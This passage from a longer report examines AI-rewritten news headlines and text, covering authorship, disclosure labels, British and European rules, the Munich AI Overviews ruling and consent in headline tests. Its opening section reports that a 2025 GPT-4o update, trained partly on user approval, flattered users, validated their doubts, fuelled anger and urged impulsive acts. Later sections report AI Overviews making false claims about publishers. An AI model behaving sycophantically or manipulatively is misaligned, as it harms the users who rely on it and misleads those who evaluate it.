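Training on user approval also went wrong in ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

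The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the buttons' effect from that of the other changes.

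OpenAI had run a live test with a small number of users before the release. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The results suggested people liked the new version. Most of OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

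People may well have liked the update, as the live test suggested. But the test's measures included the same kind of rating that the model had just been trained to attract, so a good result couldn't show whether those ratings were a good guide. A newspaper would have the same problem if it trained a model on clicks and then judged it by a live test of clicks. OpenAI published no figures from its test, so outsiders can't tell how strong the positive signals were.

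In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when live tests look good. This would give expert testers' doubts more weight than they had in April.

### Clicks and accuracy in the same experiment

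No published live experiment seems to have measured both real clicks and truthfulness for a model trained on audience response. Of these two, Meta measured only real clicks, and El and Zou measured only a form of truthfulness.

Baidu's work on headlines comes closest. In its live test, machine-written headlines got more clicks and more reading time than the originals. A separate evaluation measured faithfulness, but Chen and colleagues give no faithfulness score for the original headlines, so their results don't show whether the machine-written ones were more accurate or less accurate.

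*Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a live test of a system that answers questions about advertising, trained with a reward for keeping to its sources. Likes rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, and dislikes fell from 0.26% to 0.18%. A reward for faithfulness therefore needn't make a system less popular. But these ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because so few people give them and a user may not notice a false answer.

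A company could measure both outcomes in a live test by having people check a random sample of each group's text against the product or article. About 500 texts per group would be enough to detect a rise in false claims as large as the rise in unsupported numbers in Qwen's social media posts. Detecting a rise as small as the one in Llama's sales pitches would take about 37,000 texts per group. Meta's trial produced enough variations for either sample size.

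## Authorship, disclosure and the right to refuse

If a machine-written headline wins a live test and then proves false, someone has to correct it. When a reporter writes an article alone, that person is the reporter, who chose the words, signed them and answers for them. When a language model rewrites the text and the final version is chosen by click counts, these responsibilities can fall to different people or to no one.

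### The pool headline and the rabbit video

Suppose the language model's headline about the swimming pool gets more clicks than the editor's, and so runs above a reporter's byline. An editor allowed it into the test, but the reporter may never have seen it. Editors at many newspapers have always written the headlines for other people's stories, so this is less of a break with tradition than it may seem.

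Strictly, the byline covers only the article. But readers see the reporter's name with the headline, and few know who writes headlines, so they will probably credit or blame the reporter for both.

Someone could well be blamed if a machine-written headline turns out to be false. In the editor's headline, the council approves a plan to rebuild the pool. In the machine's, the pool *will* get its rebuild. If the council runs out of money next year, only the editor's headline will still be true. The publisher is legally responsible for what it prints and can question the editor who approved the variant. If software both adds suggestions to the test and publishes the winner, the publisher is still responsible but has no staff decision to question.

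The Instagram case is worse for the writer than the pool story, where the reporter can at least talk to the editor in person. Search results showed Meta's title for the rabbit video as the title of Jeff VanderMeer's post, although he had no part in choosing it and could not edit it. Meta acknowledged only that such titles might not always be accurate.

### Style after a machine paraphrase

One way to decide who wrote a paraphrase is to ask whose writing it resembles. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues tried this in *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) with roughly paragraph-length texts, including news articles, scientific abstracts and Yelp reviews. For each subject they had a human-written text and versions by six language models, and they trained classifiers to tell these seven sources apart. Then they had ChatGPT and three other programs paraphrase the texts three times, each time starting from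 the previous paraphrase.

The best authorship classifier scored 0.77 on the original texts, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.14. Its score fell to 0.33 after one ChatGPT paraphrase, then to 0.31 and 0.29 after the second and third. When the researchers instead counted ChatGPT as the correct author of every paraphrased text, the first paraphrase lowered the score by about 7% rather than 57%. Paraphrasing changed the content much less than the style, which moved towards ChatGPT's own.

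The study is weaker evidence about individual writers. The classifiers treated all the human writers in a collection as a single author, and the other six "authors" were language models. The results therefore can't show whether a colleague would still recognise one reporter's style. Human-written text also kept its style better than text from some of the models. The researchers avoided single sentences because they didn't think a classifier could sensibly identify the author of one, so the study doesn't cover most headlines.

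Tripto and colleagues set out three views of who the author of a paraphrase is:

- **The original writer**, because the ideas are still theirs. The researchers think this suits scientific papers, where content matters most.
- **The paraphraser**, because it produced the words. Here they draw on Roland Barthes's essay *The Death of the Author*, which argues that a text is independent of its writer's intentions. They think this view suits the detection of machine text.
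- **Both**, as with any other collaboration. This would fit if people came to use language models as routinely as grammar checkers.

They conclude that the answer depends on why someone is asking, but the theories they cite fit awkwardly. They support the original writer's claim with the distinction between ideas and expression, which copyright law uses to protect a writer's expression while leaving the ideas free for others to use. Barthes also does little to support the paraphraser's claim, because if a text is independent of its writer, it is also independent of anyone who rewrites it.

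A classifier can also only help determine who chose the words. Even if the pool headline matched ChatGPT's style perfectly, the newspaper would still be responsible for it.

### Machine text in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used a detector called Pangram to look for machine text in 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, a little over half of them as machine-written and the rest as a mixture of human and machine writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

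The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and the researchers found no public policy for the other 186.

False alarms can't explain much of the 9.1%. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and at that rate fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. But some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, and a rival detector flagged only 78% of a sample that Pangram had classed as machine-written, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

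A detector also can't show how a reporter used the model. Going by the results of Tripto and colleagues, a reporter who wrote every fact and then asked ChatGPT to reword the article might well trigger the same warning as one who asked ChatGPT to write the whole thing. The audit examined articles, so it doesn't estimate how many headlines were machine-written.

Undisclosed machine text matters more if it contains more mistakes. In a separate check, the researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram classed as machine-written, and in 5 of 100 that it classed as human-written. Part of that gap may come from limited editing at the small papers that use AI most.

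### What a label does to readers

Publishers have a reason not to disclose AI authorship, because a label can make readers trust the same words less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this on a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

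The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning more about the policy, but didn't significantly affect their support for it or their general worry about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. More people know about AI now than in 2024, so a label may do less harm today.

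The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a paragraph explaining how the newsroom had used AI. They excluded six people who missed a notice despite being told to read it. Among the other 34, the share willing to subscribe was 50% with no notice, 44% with one line and 28% with the paragraph. The detailed notice also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, but not in political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed notice to the single line.

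The sample was so small that the overall fall in subscriptions from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so boredom or growing suspicion over the hour could explain some of the decline.

A Swiss study found the opposite effect on people's willingness to keep reading. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, recruited 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland in May 2024. Each read two excerpts about Swiss politics, of up to 150 words, and rated them without knowing who had written them. One group read a public broadcaster's original articles. Another read ChatGPT's rewrites of them, which makes this one of the few reader studies of true machine paraphrase. A third read articles that ChatGPT had written from just the title and opening. The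 researchers then told everyone how the texts had come about and asked whether they would like to read on. These are the average answers, from 1 to 5:

| Text | Credibility | Readability | Expertise | Willingness to read on, once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's original | 3.39 | 3.15 | 3.56 | 2.48 |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | 3.37 | 3.14 | 3.63 | 3.08 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.19 | 3.62 | 3.18 |

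Quality ratings for the originals and the rewrites barely differed, and the sample was large enough to rule out a gap of more than about 0.2 points. People who learned that ChatGPT had been involved were more willing to continue reading, perhaps out of curiosity, but they were no more willing than the others to read AI-generated news in future.

Gilardi and colleagues conclude that the disclosure made readers more willing to continue reading, but they didn't withhold it from anyone for comparison. The texts also differed between the groups, so an excerpt by ChatGPT might have stopped at a point that made readers more curious about the rest. Telling only half of each ChatGPT group would have separated the two explanations.

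None of these studies measured clicks on a real site, and only the Dutch-led study by Prajod and colleagues put the notice where people would see it before reading. The closest evidence on headlines is a 2024 survey experiment by Altay and Gilardi, in which an "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy, even if the headline was true or written by a person. This was partly because people took the label to mean that no human had been involved. That would be wrong for most newsroom headlines, so a label such as "Reworded with AI and checked by an editor" might reduce trust less.

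### Testing with the label on

A label can change which headline wins. Suppose the Eastfield site tests its machine headline without a label and gets a click rate of 2.3%, against 2.0% for the editor's. The site switches to the machine headline, then starts labelling machine text. The label puts some people off, and the click rate falls to 1.9%. The site has now replaced the editor's headline with one that does worse, even though the test measured the effect of the wording correctly.

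Putting the label in the test avoids that mistake, but if the labelled machine headline loses, the site can't tell whether readers disliked the wording or the label. It needs to test three versions: the editor's headline, the machine's without a label, and the machine's with one. Comparing the two machine versions shows the effect of the label, and comparing the labelled one with the editor's shows which the site should publish. To have a good chance of detecting a label that lowers the rate from 2.3% to 2.1%, the site would need about 90,000 impressions per version, more than many local stories get.

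The position of the label also matters. A notice at the foot of the article, as in the British experiment, can't affect whether readers click on the headline. It could affect whether they come back, which a test of clicks wouldn't measure.

Labels also give publishers who select for clicks an incentive to hide their use of machines. On Taboola, machine-made pictures did better than human-made ones only when they didn't look machine-made. If labels have a similar effect, a publisher that discloses voluntarily will lose clicks to one that doesn't, which is an argument for applying the same disclosure rule to all publishers.

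### Britain's rules for Google

Publishers whose headlines Google rewrites may care more about being able to refuse the rewrites than about having them labelled. Britain now gives them some power to refuse. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for that business. It imposed the first of these on 3 June 2026 in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

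Most of the notice came into force on 3 December 2026. Publishers can now withhold their pages from the training of Google's generative models and from "grounding", in which a model uses web pages as sources for an answer. For grounding in search, Google must let them withhold whole sections of a site now and single pages from 3 March 2027. Google must not lower a publisher's search ranking for refusing. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its generative search features, and tell publishers how often people see and click on that content there.

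The rules cover what people in Britain see, wherever the publisher is based. Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, therefore advises German site owners to check how much of their search traffic comes from Britain. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

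The rules probably do not cover machine-written headlines. The notice applies to generative features "such as AI Overviews and AI Mode", the written answers that Google shows with or instead of its list of links, and does not mention headlines. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects the controls to cover services that produce "a substantial amount of generative output" in response to users' queries. Discover shows stories without a query, and a four-word headline is hardly a substantial amount of output. A rewritten title in ordinary search results does respond to a query, but it is just as short.

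Publishers have a reasonable counterargument for Discover, where the headline often opens a machine summary of several articles, because that feature as a whole generates a good deal of text. The notes are also only the CMA's interpretation, which it can update, and the CMA expects Google to extend the controls to new features. But publishers would still have to answer the point about queries.

The ban on retaliation bars Google from presenting a publisher's pages differently to reduce clicks because that publisher has opted out. Google therefore couldn't reserve its worst machine-written headlines for publishers who refuse AI Overviews, but it could still rewrite every publisher's headlines.

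The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that some publishers had wanted Google to get their consent before using their work, rather than leaving them to opt out. They also doubted that they could realistically opt out, given how prominent AI Overviews have become. The CMA kept the opt-out and promised to monitor whether publishers get fair terms.

A few also wanted a formal way to have misattributed content corrected. The CMA decided this would be too onerous, because Google might have to handle complaints from many of the billions of sites it indexes. It pointed out that users can already give an AI answer a thumbs-down, and that publishers can withdraw a page if they remain worried. These options are little help with news, because by the time a newspaper has noticed a false summary of its story and withdrawn the page, most of the people who were going to see the summary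 may already have seen it.

### The Munich ruling

A publisher can also sue after the harm is done. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two local publishers. Google's AI Overviews had linked them to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

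German courts have long limited search engines' liability because a list of links only points to what other people have written. The Munich court decided that this protection doesn't extend to AI Overviews. The overviews were in Google's own words and included claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court also reasoned that victims of such claims would have no legal remedy if Google weren't liable. According to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, the court described the overviews as "independent, new, and substantive statements" over which Google alone has influence.

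The court rejected Google's argument that people can check an answer for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The ruling is a temporary injunction and isn't final. Google told reporters it would appeal and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate, Security Management reports.

A court that followed the Munich reasoning could treat the machine-written headline "Steam Machine price revealed" as Google's own statement, because it made a false claim that didn't come from the article. The reasoning fits less well when Google only cuts words from a title, as it did with "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", because every remaining word was the publisher's.

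Even so, the writer of the original headline might not be able to use the ruling. The Munich publishers won because the false claims were about them. The Verge would have to show that Google's headline made a false claim about The Verge, perhaps by suggesting that it had published something it hadn't. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. That theory determines who is liable for the words, but it doesn't give anyone a right to keep their original wording.

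### The European labelling duty

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI in their work to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control *and* a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

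If the Eastfield site were in Ireland, its machine headline about council spending would probably fall under the disclosure duty. But if an editor had read and approved the headline before the test, the site could publish it without a label. If a site's software put suggestions straight into a test and published the winner, the site would have a responsible publisher but no human review, so it would probably have to label the headline. Readers' clicks presumably don't count as review, since the readers haven't checked anything.

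Most newsroom paraphrases can therefore legally remain unlabelled, and probably will. An audit like the American one could find just as little disclosure in Europe without finding any breach of the Act. The exception makes some sense, because it lets newsrooms omit the label only if a person has taken responsibility for the words. It also gives them a reason to keep having an editor review the model's text before it is tested.

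Platforms would find the exception harder to use, because nobody can review millions of headlines by hand. The Act also requires the notice to be clear and visible when people first see the text. Google's notice in Discover appeared only after a tap on "See more", which would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The duty probably doesn't help Instagram's users, because the title of a rabbit video is hardly a matter of public interest.

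### The right to object to distortion

Many writers also have the right, at least on paper, to object to any change to their work that would harm their honour or reputation. This right comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and writers keep it even after selling the copyright. Lawyers call it a moral right because it protects the author's connection to the work rather than their income from it.

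Countries apply this right very differently. British law excludes work made to report current events and text written for a newspaper or magazine, so the reporter on the pool story couldn't use the right even if a machine rewrote the whole article badly. American law gives it only to makers of certain kinds of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures, so it wouldn't help VanderMeer with his video.

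Writers who have this right would still face two difficulties. A platform that puts a new title on an untouched post can argue that it hasn't altered the work. The writer must also show harm to their honour or reputation, which a merely dull title wouldn't cause. A writer would have a much stronger case against the title "BG3 players exploit children" than against "Microsoft developers using AI".

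British law separately lets people object when someone falsely names them as the author of a work, and this rule may suit machine paraphrase better. The exceptions for journalism don't apply to it. A reporter whose byline appears on an article that a model has thoroughly rewritten might have a claim. For a headline, a court would first have to accept that the byline below it names the reporter as the headline's author.

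### Asking before the test

Even a publisher with every right to change a headline might owe people a warning before it experiments on them. The best-known case is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, a 2014 study by a Facebook researcher and two university researchers. In an experiment on 689,003 people, Facebook hid some positive posts from some users and some negative posts from others, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that nobody had asked the users. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a chance to opt out.

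A headline test is usually much milder, but readers still have reason to complain. Half of them may get the less accurate headline, and none of them knows that others are reading a different one. Two neighbours could argue about the pool because one read that the council had approved a plan to rebuild it and the other read that it would be rebuilt. The test also affects the writer, whose name appears beside words they may never have seen.

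The usual reply is that companies routinely impose untested changes without consent. The Eastfield site could switch every reader to machine headlines tomorrow, and nobody would call it an experiment. A test exposes only some readers to the new version and shows whether it works. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer has called the habit of objecting only to the test the "A/B illusion".

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to the design of driverless cars. People frequently rated a randomised comparison of two policies as inappropriate even though they accepted giving either policy to everyone. Some seemed to believe that a policy needs consent if half the population gets it but not if everyone does, a view that is hard to defend.

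In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found less hostility to experiments by companies. People who found every version acceptable also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception or a lack of consent. People who disliked an experiment did so because they disliked one of its versions. A publisher can apply this by testing only headlines it would be willing to show to everyone.

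The reply about untested changes is a good defence of assigning readers at random, but it doesn't address the writers' complaint that someone has changed their words. Hollister's objection to Google's headlines would be just as strong if every reader had seen the same ones. If anything, the comparison suggests that platforms should ask writers' permission for both tested and untested changes.

Asking permission is also much easier with writers than with readers. If a site asked each reader before a headline test, the people who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and knowing about the test could change what they clicked on. A general notice that the site tests headlines, with a public list of finished tests, would avoid most of this. A writer's permission doesn't affect which readers see which version, so the comparison stays fair, although the result applies only to writers who agree.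 The short-video platform that let people edit or delete its machine-written titles still ran a randomised trial on two million of them.
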